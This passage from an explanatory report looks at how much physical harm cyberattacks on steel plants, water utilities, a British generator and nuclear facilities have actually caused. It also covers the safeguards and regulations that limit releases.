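Sources disagree about where the fire occurred in the June 2022 attack on Iranian steelmakers. A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow said that it had attacked three companies and published what appeared to be security-camera footage of a machine spewing fire and molten steel. *Cyberattack forces Iran steel company to halt production* (Debre, 2022), an Associated Press report, and *Predatory Sparrow operation against Iranian steel maker (2022)*, an entry in a legal database run by the NATO-affiliated cyber defence centre CCDCOE, both identify the plant in the footage as Khuzestan Steel. *Predatory Sparrow*, a BBC article by Tidy, places the fire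 at Mobarakeh Steel, whose chief executive said that its operations were unaffected and nobody was hurt.

Khuzestan Steel said that a cyberattack had forced it to stop production, so an attack of some kind almost certainly took place. The evidence that it caused the fire is weaker, since it consists mainly of the group's own claim and video. An Iranian opposition activist who investigates hacking told Tidy that he believed the footage was genuine and pointed to other videos of the same fire, but the footage, even if genuine, does not show what started the fire.

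Little is known about how the group came to know the plant. The Jerusalem Post quotes Omree Wechsler, a cyber expert at Tel Aviv University, as saying that such an attack would probably have required intelligence agents to penetrate the companies, perhaps physically. The group said it acted carefully "to protect innocent individuals", and the footage shows workers leaving the area before the fire. If the group waited for them to leave, it deliberately prevented the last condition in the chain, which is that people are exposed.

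The reported damage in the three cases at Natanz and the steel plants was to equipment, and no account describes a toxic cloud or injured neighbours. These cases are weak evidence of what a future attacker could do at a chemical plant, because there are only three and the attackers in two of them apparently tried to limit the harm.

### Designing for an intruder who gets in

The second edition of IEC 61511, published in 2016, requires companies to assess the security of the safety instrumented system. They must identify threats to the system, consider the possible consequences and decide what further protection it needs. The assessment can reveal a shared network or an unprotected workstation. It produces a judgement rather than a number, and its quality depends on whether the safety engineers and security staff talk to each other. Wyman notes that US government guidance had to include an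 instruction to do so.

Idaho National Laboratory's *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed Engineering* (2021) describes a method that assumes skilled and determined attackers will get into any network they target. Engineers begin with the worst events that could happen at their site and identify the devices that would make each one possible. They then work out how an attacker might reach those devices, and change the plant so that the attack fails or does less damage. For the heated vessel, they might choose a steam supply that cannot heat the liquid to a dangerous temperature, whatever the controller commands. A broader approach, cyber-informed engineering, applies the same thinking from the first stages of design, when engineers have the most options.

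The US Department of Energy adopted a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering in June 2022, and Idaho National Laboratory is still promoting and applying the approach. In *Consequence-driven Cyber-informed engineering*, an article for the laboratory, Oberhaus (2025) presents the consequence-driven method as a way to support utilities. The laboratory's *CIE Workbook Workshop*, also from 2025, applies the broader approach to voltage control on an electricity grid. According to Industrial Cyber's *Harnessing power of CIE, CCE methodologies to build resilience across critical infrastructure*, both methods can be adapted to other industries.

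Chemical plants may be slow to benefit because Idaho National Laboratory reserves its most intensive projects for organisations whose services are highly critical to national security. An ordinary chemical plant would probably have to apply the method itself or pay a consultant. The laboratory's publications show that engineers use these methods, but the publications do not measure whether a damaging attack has become less likely.

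Plants can also rely more on safeguards that contain no software, such as the relief valve, but these must be in working order. Many relief valves have a hand-operated isolation valve beside them, which staff close to remove the relief valve for maintenance. If they forget to reopen it, the relief valve cannot protect the vessel. Companies that checked found isolation valves wrongly closed between 1 and 4 per cent of the time, even where the valves were tagged as sealed open. Bridges and colleagues therefore say that a relief valve with ordinary isolation valves should be given a failure probability of 0.1, not 0.01, until the plant has shown by independent audit that such mistakes are rare or has installed something more reliable. In the worked example, that change alone would raise the chance of a release from one in a hundred to one in ten for each attempt that defeats both computer layers.

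Plants can reduce this risk without adding a computer. They can fit two relief valves with a switching valve that always leaves one path open, or use a system of keys that prevents start-up until the path is clear. Bridges and colleagues also list an electronic position switch that blocks start-up. It helps guard against forgetfulness, but an intruder could tamper with it.

Maintenance is a more general difficulty. Bridges and colleagues say failure to maintain and check safeguards has been a "huge problem" throughout the method's history. They count each discovery of a failed safeguard as a near miss, and think companies should report 20 to 100 near misses for every accident that causes a loss. They put the actual number at about two. A plant that does not record these discoveries cannot know whether the 0.01 in its calculations is right for its relief valves.

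## What harm have simple intrusions into water and chemical-dosing controllers done?

The best-known attacks on water utilities have been much simpler than Triton, whose intruders spent months working their way to one plant's safety controllers. An attacker finds a PLC reachable from the internet, logs in with a weak or default password, and changes whatever the device allows. Such intrusions have stopped pumps, overflowed a tank and cut water pressure, but no published account of them reports an injury or a release of toxic chemicals.

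### Why so many controllers are within reach

The United States has roughly 151,000 water systems, and about a third of them serve residential communities all year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). A small utility may have only a few staff and wells, tanks and pumping stations miles apart, so remote access saves them driving between sites. The cheapest way to get it is often a cellular modem, which connects the PLC to the mobile phone network. If the modem is directly exposed to the internet, anyone who finds its address can try to log in.

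Paganini (2026) reports in *CISA Warns Water Utilities* that many of the controllers attacked in July 2026 had no firewall or gateway in front of them. CISA (2026) warned that even a utility with good security can miss a modem, because operators, suppliers or contractors may have installed it without documenting it.

Weak passwords make this worse. Many utilities hire contractors to set up their controls, and some contractors leave the manufacturer's default password in place. They may also set up every customer's controls in much the same way, so an intruder who gets into one utility can get into others by the same method. Saman Zonouz of Georgia Tech and his colleagues found more than 7,000 PLCs open to the internet at sites including water works, hospitals and airports, according to WABE's *Expert says Georgia water system attack highlights critical security deficiencies*. They could log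 in to many of them with the original usernames and passwords. When they told the owners, 30 per cent took the devices offline, which suggests that warnings alone don't solve most of the problem.

American water utilities also face few binding cybersecurity rules, and only about 420 plants belong to WaterISAC, the sector's group for sharing security information. Joshua Corman of the Institute for Security and Technology, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, said under half a percent of utilities were paying attention to cybersecurity. That is too harsh, since a utility can change its passwords without joining WaterISAC, and two-thirds of the systems in his total are not year-round community supplies.

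### What limits a chemical overdose

Water treatment plants add chemicals in small, measured amounts. Chlorine kills microbes, and sodium hydroxide, a caustic, makes the water less corrosive to pipes. A dosing pump draws the chemical from a tank and injects it into the water. A PLC sets the pump's speed, usually in proportion to the flow, and may adjust it using a sensor further downstream. An intruder who controls the PLC can set a much higher dose, but the amount that reaches a tap also depends on factors the PLC cannot change.

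The dose is the amount of chemical the pump delivers divided by the amount of water passing it. Suppose a treatment plant adds 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre with its pump running at a third of full capacity. The pump can raise the dose to at most 6 milligrams per litre, whatever number someone types into the control screen. At full capacity, a tank holding one day's supply at the normal rate will be empty in eight hours.

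Storage dilutes the excess chlorine further. Suppose staff stop the pump after an hour, and the treated water flows into a reservoir that holds twelve hours' production. If that hour's water, at 6 milligrams per litre, mixes completely with eleven hours' water at 2, the average is about 2.3. The US limit for chlorine in drinking water is 4 milligrams per litre, averaged over a year.

Sensors downstream can raise an alarm or stop the pump, and staff take samples by hand, which an intruder on the network cannot alter. But an alarm that reaches staff through a hacked PLC is not an independent layer of protection. These safeguards can also fail without an intruder. In 1992 a fault in the fluoride equipment at Hooper Bay, a village in Alaska, killed one person and made an estimated 296 ill.

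### Two reported attempts at poisoning

Only two of the well-known cases involve a chemical dose, and both are in doubt.

In April 2020, attackers reached control systems at several Israeli water sites. *The Cyberattacks on the U.S Water Sector and the Iran Question*, a CSIS commentary by Nikita Shah, lists this among Iran's operations and describes it as an attempt to poison the supply by raising chlorine levels. Israeli officials said they stopped the attack before it did harm, and Iran denied involvement. Israel has not published technical evidence that would show whether the intruders changed a dose or only reached equipment that would have let them do so. Faulkner's *Cyber-attacks against Israel's water infrastructure* reports two later attacks on agricultural pumps, which Israel's water authority said caused no damage.

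The other case is from Oldsmar, a small city in Florida. On 5 February 2021, an operator at its water works saw the cursor move across his screen and raise the setting for sodium hydroxide from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. He restored the original setting within minutes. The county sheriff announced an attack by an unknown intruder, and federal agencies issued an advisory about the plant's poor password security. The sheriff also said that the water would have taken more than a day to reach customers and that other checks would have caught the change.

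Two years later, the former city manager said an employee had probably caused the change by mistake and called it a "non-event". The FBI said it could not confirm a targeted intrusion. Oldsmar therefore does not belong in counts of attacks, though many still include it. It is also a poor test of whether the pump, tank or sensors would limit an overdose, because the operator acted first.

### Pumps, tanks and a dam

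The next three cases are firmer, and in each of them the attackers interfered with water rather than chemicals.

In November 2023, CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, broke into a PLC at the water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, according to Security Boulevard's *Iranian Attackers Are Targeting U.S. Energy, Water Systems, Federal Agencies Say* (2026). The PLC, which helped regulate pressure at a booster station, was exposed to the internet and still had its default password. The group defaced its screen with a political message. Staff switched to manual operation and the water kept flowing. teiss reports that the group said it chose the equipment because its software was made in Israel, so it probably wasn't targeting the town. The wider campaign compromised at least 75 devices in several industries.

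In January 2024, intruders made a water tank in Muleshoe, Texas, overflow for at least half an hour, until staff switched to manual control. A group called Cyber Army of Russia Reborn posted a video of someone operating the town's control screens. The US Treasury later sanctioned two of the group's members and said the group's attacks on Muleshoe and another Texas town had wasted tens of thousands of gallons of water. The security firm Mandiant linked the group to Russian military intelligence.

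In April 2025, someone opened a valve at a small dam in Bremanger, Norway, through a control panel that had a weak password. That August, the head of Norway's security service blamed pro-Russian hackers. The valve released about 500 litres a second for four hours before anyone noticed, some 7 million litres in all. Nobody was hurt, and the river could carry many times that flow. The size of the valve and the riverbed limited the damage, much as the size of a dosing pump limits an overdose.

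### The American water attacks of July 2026

The largest known wave of intrusions began on 26 July 2026, five months into a war between the United States and Iran. Within two days, attackers had hit more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. FBI and EPA's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), an alert issued on 30 July, said utilities in at least seven states had reported incidents.

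The attackers connected to exposed PLCs and changed their passwords and network addresses, which locked staff out and disconnected the devices. Operators could no longer see what their equipment was doing, and in some cases could not control it. Staff lost readings from PLCs that only monitored tanks, while pumps run by other PLCs could stop.

Braham, a city of about 1,700 people, lost the use of its well and treatment plant. For a few hours it could supply only the water already in its tower, and it asked residents to use as little as possible, according to Stengle and Tucker's *Iran-style hackers shut down a Minnesota town's water plant* (2026). Plymouth, a city of 80,000, kept its water running and had its communications back by Tuesday afternoon. South St. Paul lost some automatic controls, but its staff maintained normal service, according to MPR News' *Officials in Minnesota cities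 say cyberattacks targeted water systems* (2026). Michigan reported nine affected systems and no known threat to health, according to Michigan Public's *FBI investigates as Michigan joins Minnesota in reporting cyberattacks* (2026).

The most serious disruption was in Clayton County, Georgia, where the water authority serves more than 250,000 people. A pump station failed at about one in the morning on 27 July, and some customers had low pressure or no water until about four. The authority told customers to boil their water and lifted the notice the next day, after tests showed the water was safe. A week later it said that unauthorised cyber activity "may have caused or contributed to the disruption". Small Wars Journal's *Mapping Iran's Cyberattack on American Water Infrastructure* (2026) says that attackers locked out the operators and shut the station down, but the authority has not confirmed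 this.

When pressure drops, untreated groundwater can seep into the pipes, so utilities issue boil-water notices as a precaution while they wait for laboratory tests. These notices are common. Ten days before the Clayton County failure, the City of Atlanta Department of Watershed Management (2026) issued one that affected 47,800 customers after a power cut at a pump station. A Minnesota health official quoted in The Minnesota Star Tribune's *'Perfect storm' led to Twin Cities suburban boil water advisory* counted 13 in the state in one year, all because of lost pressure. The Clayton County failure, if it was an attack, did about as much harm as an ordinary breakdown.

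#### How many utilities were hit?

The published totals measure different things. Musheno (2026), in *Mapping Iranian Cyberattacks on U.S. Water Systems*, used press reports to count the attacks by state. Small Wars Journal's summary of that count lists 55 attacks: 36 in Minnesota, nine in Michigan, three in Georgia, two in New Jersey and one in each of five other states. It says the highest severity rating was medium, given only to the Clayton County attack. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* gives a larger number of states, citing unnamed sources.

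In August, CISA said it had observed malicious activity against more than 100 internet-exposed systems in the sector during July, as quoted in Food Manufacturing's *Water System PLCs Flooded by Cyber Attacks*. One utility may have several exposed systems, so this does not mean that 100 utilities were attacked, as some headlines claimed. CISA also described the systems as targeted, which does not mean every attack succeeded. Even a confirmed intrusion may have had no effect on customers. Minnesota counted a system as affected if investigators found malicious activity in its technology, whether or not the water stopped.

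Accounts of the overall damage conflict too. SecureWorld's *Over 100 U.S. Water Utilities Targeted in July Alone, CISA Confirms* (2026) reports that, according to CISA, none of the attacks caused significant disruption, and describes them as largely attempts to explore and gain access. Yet CISA said in its own alert of 30 July that they had led to boil-water notices and "sustained manual operations", and the FBI and EPA reported flooding as well as lost pressure. Shah credits the quick switch to manual control with preventing flooding and contamination. This fits the evidence on contamination, which no agency has reported, but seems only partly true of flooding.

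The advice to utilities was mostly inexpensive to follow: disconnecting the PLCs from the open internet, changing the passwords and practising running the works by hand. The FBI and EPA also told them to keep the controllers' key switches in the "run" position, which would have hindered the Triton intruders. By late November, utilities in 26 states had signed up with a new assistance centre, according to Nextgov's *Water utilities in 26 states have signed up for cyber help* (2026).

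### Was it Iran?

US agencies had blamed Iran for earlier attacks of this kind. In April, EPA (2026) warned with the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency (NSA) that Iranian-affiliated attackers were disrupting control equipment at American water systems. On 22 July, days before the Minnesota attacks, federal agencies again warned of Iranian hackers.

Responsibility for the late-July wave of attacks is less certain. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. spy agencies suspect Iran launched cyberattack on Minnesota water facilities* (2026), US intelligence agencies assessed that Iran was likely responsible for the Minnesota attacks but had not reached a definite conclusion. The FBI declined to name a culprit. President Trump blamed Minnesota's state government without giving evidence, while its governor, Tim Walz, pointed to Iran. Investigators in Minnesota had not determined whether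 one group caused all the incidents there.

Al Habtoor Research Centre's *Iran's Water Signal* reports that CyberAv3ngers claimed responsibility on Telegram and said it had attacked Minnesota "only to warn". The claim is weak evidence because, as Shah notes, Iranian groups routinely exaggerate what they have done. Shah also treats the choice of PLCs as a sign of Iranian work, but attackers linked to Russia have targeted poorly protected water controls too, and the method requires too little skill to point to any particular attacker.

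An Iranian link is still the best explanation, given the timing, the group's record and the intelligence assessment. Robert Lee of Dragos agrees that it was "probably Iran", but warns that another country could have staged the attacks to look Iranian. Even if the attacks were linked to Iran, Shah thinks that mid-level operators may have acted without instructions from the country's leaders, whose communications the war had damaged.

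### The British generator

On 22 August 2026, the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a British power plant for four days in July. The government confirmed a cyber incident at "a small-scale energy generator" and said the wider energy system was never at risk (The Irish Times, 2026). The energy minister, Michael Shanks, called the generator "tiny" and said nobody lost power (Envirotec, 2026). Media accounts describe a gas-fired plant of about 15 megawatts that runs when demand is high, according to LevelBlue, a security company.

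Almost everything else comes from the Telegraph's story, which other newspapers largely repeated, as SecurityWeek's *Iran-Linked Hackers Shut Down UK Power Plant for Four Days* points out. The government has not named the site or formally blamed anyone, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*. It is also unclear how the intruders got in and whether they stopped the generator themselves or its owner shut it down as a precaution. If the owner shut it down, the four days offline might reflect a slow recovery and be little evidence of what the attackers could do.

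Markus Mueller of the security firm Nozomi Networks told Axios that he had medium confidence that the same attacker was behind the British and American incidents (*AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities*, 2026). He may be right, but no British agency has published technical evidence that would let outsiders check.

### What the cases have in common

| Case | Access | Process changed | Material released | People hurt |
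|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 2020 | Control systems at several sites; route not officially described | Reported attempt to raise chlorine levels | None reported | None reported |
| Oldsmar, 2021 | Possibly none; staff error suspected | Sodium hydroxide setting, for a few minutes | None | None |
| Aliquippa, 2023 | Exposed PLC with default password | Pressure control, until staff took over | None reported | None reported |
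| Muleshoe, 2024 | Remote access to control screens | Tank filled until it overflowed | Water | None reported |
| Bremanger dam, 2025 | Online control panel with weak password | Valve opened for four hours | Water | None |
| US water systems, July 2026 | Exposed PLCs, often through cellular modems | Staff locked out; some pumps and plants stopped | Water, in reported flooding | None reported |
| British generator, 2026 | Unknown | Generator offline for four days | None reported | None reported |

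Simple attacks can evidently interrupt a water supply, and in Minnesota they reached more than 30 water systems within two days. They have done little harm partly because staff could run the pumps by hand and towers held enough water for a few hours. The attackers' aims probably mattered too. Shah argues that they wanted frightening headlines more than damage, and the CyberAv3ngers statement, if genuine, supports this.

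The empty last column is weak evidence that water works are safe from someone who wants to poison people. Even if the 55 attacks in the CSIS count had all been independent, failed attempts to cause a poisoning, a success rate as high as about 5 per cent would still be plausible, by the common rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of attempts (3 ÷ 55). The real evidence is much weaker. The attacks were not independent, because most used the same method on the same kind of equipment within a few days, and there is no sign that any of them was an attempt to poison anyone.

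We can learn even less from these cases about chemical plants. Most of the intruders reached a single device that controlled a pump or a valve, and did not need to understand a dangerous process or defeat a separate safety system. A better-prepared group would face more obstacles at a chemical plant but could do much more harm, and we cannot tell from seven incidents involving water and one small generator how often it would succeed. The methods may also change. In August, NSA (2026) warned of AI-generated attack scripts aimed at a different make of PLC, used in several industries, including chemical processing.

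The record probably also leaves out some intrusions. Staff notice a lockout because they can no longer log in, but changes to a PLC's program can go unnoticed. At least one utility told the FBI that it had found altered PLC programs at several of its sites, and the advisory of 22 July said that Iranian hackers had changed programs so that equipment could become unsafe without alerting anyone. Operators still see a normal display in such cases, so a utility that has not compared its running programs with a clean copy would not know there was an intrusion to report.

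## Could a cyberattack make a nuclear facility release radiation?

The refinery in the Triton attack became safe once its controllers had stopped it, but a nuclear reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after shutdown and can melt if nothing carries that heat away. To cause a release, an attack would generally have to stop the cooling and its backups for hours, and the structure around the reactor would have to let radioactive material out. No publicly known cyberattack has come close to this, although intruders and malware have reached computers at several nuclear sites. Two accidental computer faults have also led to reactor shutdowns.

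### Why stopping the reactor is not enough

A reactor makes heat by splitting uranium atoms in a chain reaction. Control rods absorb the neutrons that sustain the reaction, and inserting the rods into the core stops the reaction within seconds. But the fragments of the split atoms are radioactive and keep giving off heat, called decay heat, which operators cannot switch off.

According to Engineering Library's *Decay Heat*, a reactor's heat output falls to roughly 7 per cent of its earlier power immediately after shutdown, 2 per cent within the first hour and 1 per cent within the first day. Touran (2011), a nuclear engineer, gives similar figures. A large power reactor might produce 3,000 megawatts of heat, about a third of which becomes electricity. It would still give off some 210 megawatts just after shutdown, 60 within an hour and 30 after a day. Even 30 megawatts can boil away nearly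 50 tonnes of water an hour if the water is already at boiling point. After the first day the heat declines more slowly and remains significant for weeks or months.

A reactor that has shut down therefore still needs water, usually pumps and power to move it, and somewhere to send the heat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) calls this destination the ultimate heat sink. The NRC's *Ultimate Heat Sink* says it may be an ocean, a lake or a river, and that it must be able to absorb the heat after an accident as well as after a normal shutdown.

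The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan shows how a loss of cooling leads to a release. An earthquake cut the plant's outside power on 11 March, and the three running reactors shut down automatically. Diesel generators then powered the cooling. Less than an hour later, a tsunami flooded most of the generators and the equipment that distributed their power. Over the next hours and days, the water around the fuel boiled away and the fuel melted. The fuel's metal casing reacted with steam to make hydrogen, which exploded in the reactor buildings. Radioactive gas escaped through leaks in the containment, the steel and concrete shell around each reactor, and through vents that operators opened to relieve the pressure.

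The flood was a common-cause failure because it disabled generators that were supposed to back each other up. An intruder would have to cause a similar failure through software and sustain it while staff tried to restore the cooling. If a false command stops a pump without damaging it, staff can usually restart it much sooner than they could repair a flooded one.

### What stands in an attacker's way

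The reactor protection system does the job that a safety instrumented system does in a chemical plant. It takes readings from several separate channels and inserts the control rods if enough readings pass a limit. In many designs electromagnets hold the rods above the core, so a power cut makes them drop. Emergency cooling usually can't fail safe in this way, so plants have several sets of pumps with separate power supplies, and some pumps run on the reactor's own steam.

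Restrictions on network connections are another obstacle. According to a statement quoted in OODA Loop (2003), NRC rules required safety systems "to be isolated or have send-only communication" with other systems. A send-only link, like the one-way gateways at some chemical plants, does not stop software that someone carries in on a laptop or memory stick, and Stuxnet reached a site with no internet connection.

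Many older plants also use relays, gauges and switches that contain no software. Operators can shut down the reactor by hand and start some equipment without using the plant's main computers. Since Fukushima, many plants have also kept portable pumps and generators, which an intruder on the plant network cannot reach.

If all of this fails, the containment may still hold. When about half of one reactor's core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the containment kept in nearly all the radioactive material. Fukushima's containments leaked, however, so containment substantially reduces the risk of a release but doesn't eliminate it.

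In June 2026 an attack on a transformer station cut outside power to Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant for the 19th time since the full-scale invasion began, according to Sweden Herald's *No electricity at Zaporizhia nuclear power plant after attack, IAEA says* (2026). Diesel generators ran the cooling, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) said radioactivity had not risen. This is good evidence that losing grid power is not enough to cause a release, but weaker evidence about a plant in full operation. Zaporizhzhia's six reactors stopped generating power in 2022, and their fuel has cooled a great deal since then.

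### What digital equipment and new designs change

As analogue equipment wears out, nuclear plants usually replace it with digital equipment. In a white paper for the nuclear sector, Dragos expects this to make air gaps harder to maintain. Dragos sells industrial security, but its point is hard to dispute because chemical plants lost much of their isolation in the same way.

Digital protection systems also make shared faults matter more. Suppose a system has four channels and acts when any two detect a problem, and each channel fails once in 100 demands. The system fails only if at least three channels fail at once, which would happen by chance about four times in a million demands. Suppose also that all four channels run the same software, and a hidden error in it disables them all once in 10,000 demands. The shared error is about 25 times as likely as the chance failures, and adding a fifth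 identical channel would hardly help. Malicious code that reached all four channels would also disable the system. For this reason, some digital plants keep a simple hard-wired shutdown system as a backup.

Small modular reactors, which companies plan to build largely in factories, could be more exposed to cyberattacks in some respects. Nuclear Engineering International, summarising a report by the London research institute Chatham House, says they will be less customised than today's plants and will need remote access, so operators cannot isolate them completely. There may also be many more of them. But many of these designs remove decay heat by natural circulation, without pumps, so an intruder might have less to switch off. Which effect matters more will depend on the design.

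### What has happened so far

| Facility and year | Cause | Effect | Were safety functions affected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davis-Besse, US, 2003 | Internet worm | Two monitoring computers unavailable for hours | No |
| Browns Ferry, US, 2006 | Excess traffic on the plant's network | Two reactor pumps stopped; operators shut the reactor down | No, but the event put demands on them |
| Hatch, US, 2008 | Software update on an office-network computer | Automatic shutdown; 48 hours offline | They acted on bad data but still worked |
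| Korea Hydro & Nuclear Power, South Korea, 2014 | Hackers | Stolen documents published online | No; office systems only |
| Chernobyl, Ukraine, 2017 | NotPetya malware | Radiation-monitoring computers lost | No; monitoring only |
| Kudankulam, India, 2019 | Spying malware | Infected office computer | No, according to the operator |

The worm at Davis-Besse, called Slammer, was spreading across the internet and had no particular target. The NRC (2003) traced it to a consultant's data line that bypassed the company's firewall. The NRC had warned operators about such connections eleven months earlier, but the company's computer staff dealt with the warning without telling the plant's computer engineers. Those engineers also didn't know that Microsoft had issued a fix six months before.

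A display that summarises the reactor's condition was unavailable for almost five hours, and the plant's process computer for just over six. Operators use both to follow pressure and temperature during an accident, though neither is formally classed as safety equipment, CBS News reported. An analogue backup to the display kept working, according to Information Security News. As the NRC said, the worm did not affect the plant's control and protection functions. But the reactor had been shut for almost a year because of a hole in its lid, so the incident did not show how staff would cope without these systems in an emergency.

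The Browns Ferry reactor was running when excess network traffic made the controllers for both recirculation pumps, which drive water through the core, stop responding. Procedures required operators to shut the reactor down by hand. The same traffic disabled a water treatment controller at the same time, even though it had a built-in duplicate. The NRC (2007) found that only non-safety devices had failed, but that the event had "unnecessarily challenged" the safety systems.

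Nobody established where the traffic came from. Three Mile Island Alert's *"Data storm" blamed for nuclear-plant shutdown* says the water-treatment controller apparently caused it, but the NRC thought that controller might also have been disrupted by it. A US House committee asked the NRC to investigate further. Eric Byres, an industrial security expert who was consulted, suspected faulty networking code in the controllers. He told IT World Canada that the incident was serious but nowhere near a meltdown.

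At the Hatch nuclear plant, an engineer updated a computer on the business network that shared data with a plant control system. Restarting the computer reset data in the control system, and the safety systems responded to the missing data as if cooling water had dropped (Krebs 2008, *Cyber Incident Blamed for Nuclear Power Plant Shutdown*). They safely shut the reactor down. A link that only let data out of the plant would have prevented the error, because the office computer could not have changed anything inside.

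The deliberate intrusions did less to the plants. In December 2014, hackers published designs, manuals and staff details from South Korea's nuclear operator and demanded that it close three reactors. The operator refused and said its reactor controls were on a separate network. South Korean prosecutors later blamed North Korea. At Kudankulam, the Indian operator first denied an attack, then confirmed that malware had infected a computer on its administrative network. It said the plant's internal systems were isolated from that network but published little that would let outsiders check this.

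The NotPetya malware hit Chernobyl in June 2017 as it spread from Ukrainian businesses to organisations around the world. The plant's last reactor had closed in 2000. Staff measured radiation by hand until the computers were working again. Losing the computers could have delayed a warning about a leak, but it could not have caused a leak.

No publicly known incident in 2025 or 2026 disabled a reactor's safety functions either. In July 2025, hackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to reach systems at the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The Department of Energy said the attack affected very few systems. The British generator that went offline in July 2026 was gas-fired, not nuclear.

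On 1 November 2026, intruders used Ukraine's air-raid app to send false warnings of radiation and a nuclear attack, and Russia's emergency app broadcast similar messages hours later. *Ukraine and Russia hit by hoax nuclear threat alerts after cyberattacks* (Cook, 2026) reports that millions of people received them. Ukraine's air force denied that there was any radiation threat. Attackers can evidently cause a radiation scare without attacking a nuclear facility.

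The record of incidents is probably incomplete. Chatham House notes that operators, regulators and governments worry about revealing sensitive data and losing public trust, which gives them reasons not to disclose them.

### Other places that hold radioactive material

Cooling is most urgent at power reactors because the fuel's decay heat is greatest just after shutdown. Spent fuel spends its first years in deep pools of water. It gives off far less heat by then, so staff usually have much longer to restore lost cooling. Operators may later move it to dry casks. US rules require these to shed heat without an active cooling system, as the NRC explains, so an intruder has no pumps to stop.

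Reprocessing plants dissolve spent fuel to recover uranium and plutonium. They can hold large amounts of radioactive material, including liquid waste that needs continuous cooling, and they have the ordinary hazards of a chemical plant. Their waste is older than the fuel in a reactor that has just shut down, so it generally heats up more slowly if cooling fails. Research reactors are mostly much smaller than power reactors, and many need no pumped cooling after shutdown, though designs vary widely.

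To cause a release from the radioactive sources in hospitals and factories, someone generally has to remove or break open the source, because there is no process that software could drive out of control. That happened in Goiânia, Brazil, in 1987, when scavengers took apart an abandoned radiotherapy machine and four people died. A hacker might help a thief by interfering with alarms or records, but would not cause a release remotely.

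### How many people have reactor accidents killed?

The 1986 explosion at Chernobyl killed two workers within hours. Doctors diagnosed acute radiation sickness in 134 plant staff and emergency workers, of whom 28 died within months. UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, later counted about 19,000 thyroid cancers diagnosed between 1991 and 2015 in people from the affected regions who were children or teenagers at the time of the accident. It attributed roughly a quarter of them to radiation. Thyroid cancer is usually treatable, and the committee knew of 15 deaths by 2005.

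Deaths from other cancers can only be projected, because they would be too small a share of all cancers to confirm by counting. The Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and governments, projected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among the about 600,000 people with the highest exposure. The International Agency for Research on Cancer projected about 16,000 deaths across Europe by 2065, with wide uncertainty.

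Nobody died of acute radiation sickness at Fukushima. UNSCEAR has found no documented harm to residents' health that it can attribute directly to radiation. In 2018 the Japanese government accepted one worker's death from lung cancer as work-related, but under compensation rules that do not require proof that radiation caused the disease.

The nuclear evacuation at Fukushima clearly killed many more people than radiation is known to have done. Fukushima prefecture has recorded more than 2,300 "disaster-related" deaths, from causes such as interrupted medical care, exhaustion and suicide. This total overstates the toll of the nuclear evacuation because some of these people had fled the earthquake or tsunami, not the reactors. Dozens of hospital and nursing-home patients died during or soon after hurried transfers. No comparable count exists for Chernobyl's evacuees.

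A release after a cyberattack on a reactor's cooling system would probably resemble Fukushima more than Chernobyl, where the chain reaction ran out of control in a reactor without a full containment structure. The authorities' decisions about whom to evacuate, and how quickly, could then matter as much as the radiation dose.

### How serious do experts think the risk is?

British officials do not expect a cyberattack on a nuclear plant to cause contamination. The worst case in an earlier edition of the national risk register was a controlled shutdown, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* merged cyberattacks into a broader entry on malicious attacks against civil nuclear sites. *UK's nuclear plants face risks of AI-powered cyber-attacks and insider threats* (Pashby, 2026) quotes the plant operator EDF, which points out that the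 new scenario is also one of disruption. In that scenario, normal operations stop until investigators have shown that the safety systems are unaffected.

The UK government does describe a physical attack that contaminates land outside the site, but that scenario follows a different rule from the cyberattack one. The *National Risk Register 2023* (2023) generally uses the worst plausible version of a risk and leaves out highly unlikely variations. The Cabinet Office's *Conventional attack* calls the physical attack extremely unlikely, and explains that nuclear law requires planning for events "far beyond a reasonable worst-case". The register therefore supports the view that a release caused by hacking is improbable, but it does not rule one out.

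Other experts are more worried. An earlier Chatham House study drew on interviews with 30 practitioners from more than eight countries. According to Security Buyer's *Nuclear facilities under-prepared for serious cyber attacks*, the study concluded that the risk was growing because plants were adopting digital systems and commercial software while senior managers knew too little about the danger. The interviews are useful evidence about how plants are run, and the Davis-Besse case supports them, but they cannot show how often an intrusion would get past a reactor's protection.

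Insiders are also a concern. Rob Demain, who runs the security firm e2e-assure, told Pashby that plants must now assume an attacker "may already have a way in". Someone with legitimate access could carry software past a send-only link, and might also be able to tamper with equipment by hand. The IAEA also treats hacking as a possible aid to sabotage, and its *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* says that cyberattacks can "contribute to" physical damage or help disable safety systems.

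These assessments conflict less than they seem to, because British officials are judging what an attack would probably do, while Chatham House was judging how well plants had prepared. Neither gives a probability of a release, and the six incidents in the table are too few and too unlike a determined attack to estimate one from. The physical barriers make a release by hacking alone look very unlikely at a well-run power reactor. More plausibly, an intrusion could add to the harm of a physical attack or a natural disaster, for instance by blanking the displays operators need while trying to restore cooling.

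## What do the IAEA and national regulators ask of nuclear operators?

The IAEA advises nuclear operators to match the protection of each computer to the harm its misuse could do. The strictest requirements therefore apply to the few systems that prevent a release. The agency cannot enforce this advice, but national regulators can, and those in the United States and Britain have taken different approaches.

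### Why the IAEA's guidance does not bind states

The IAEA has no power to inspect a country's nuclear security, which its members treat as a national responsibility. It reviews security only when the government invites it. The agency is best known for its inspectors, but their job is to check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, under legal agreements that each country has signed.

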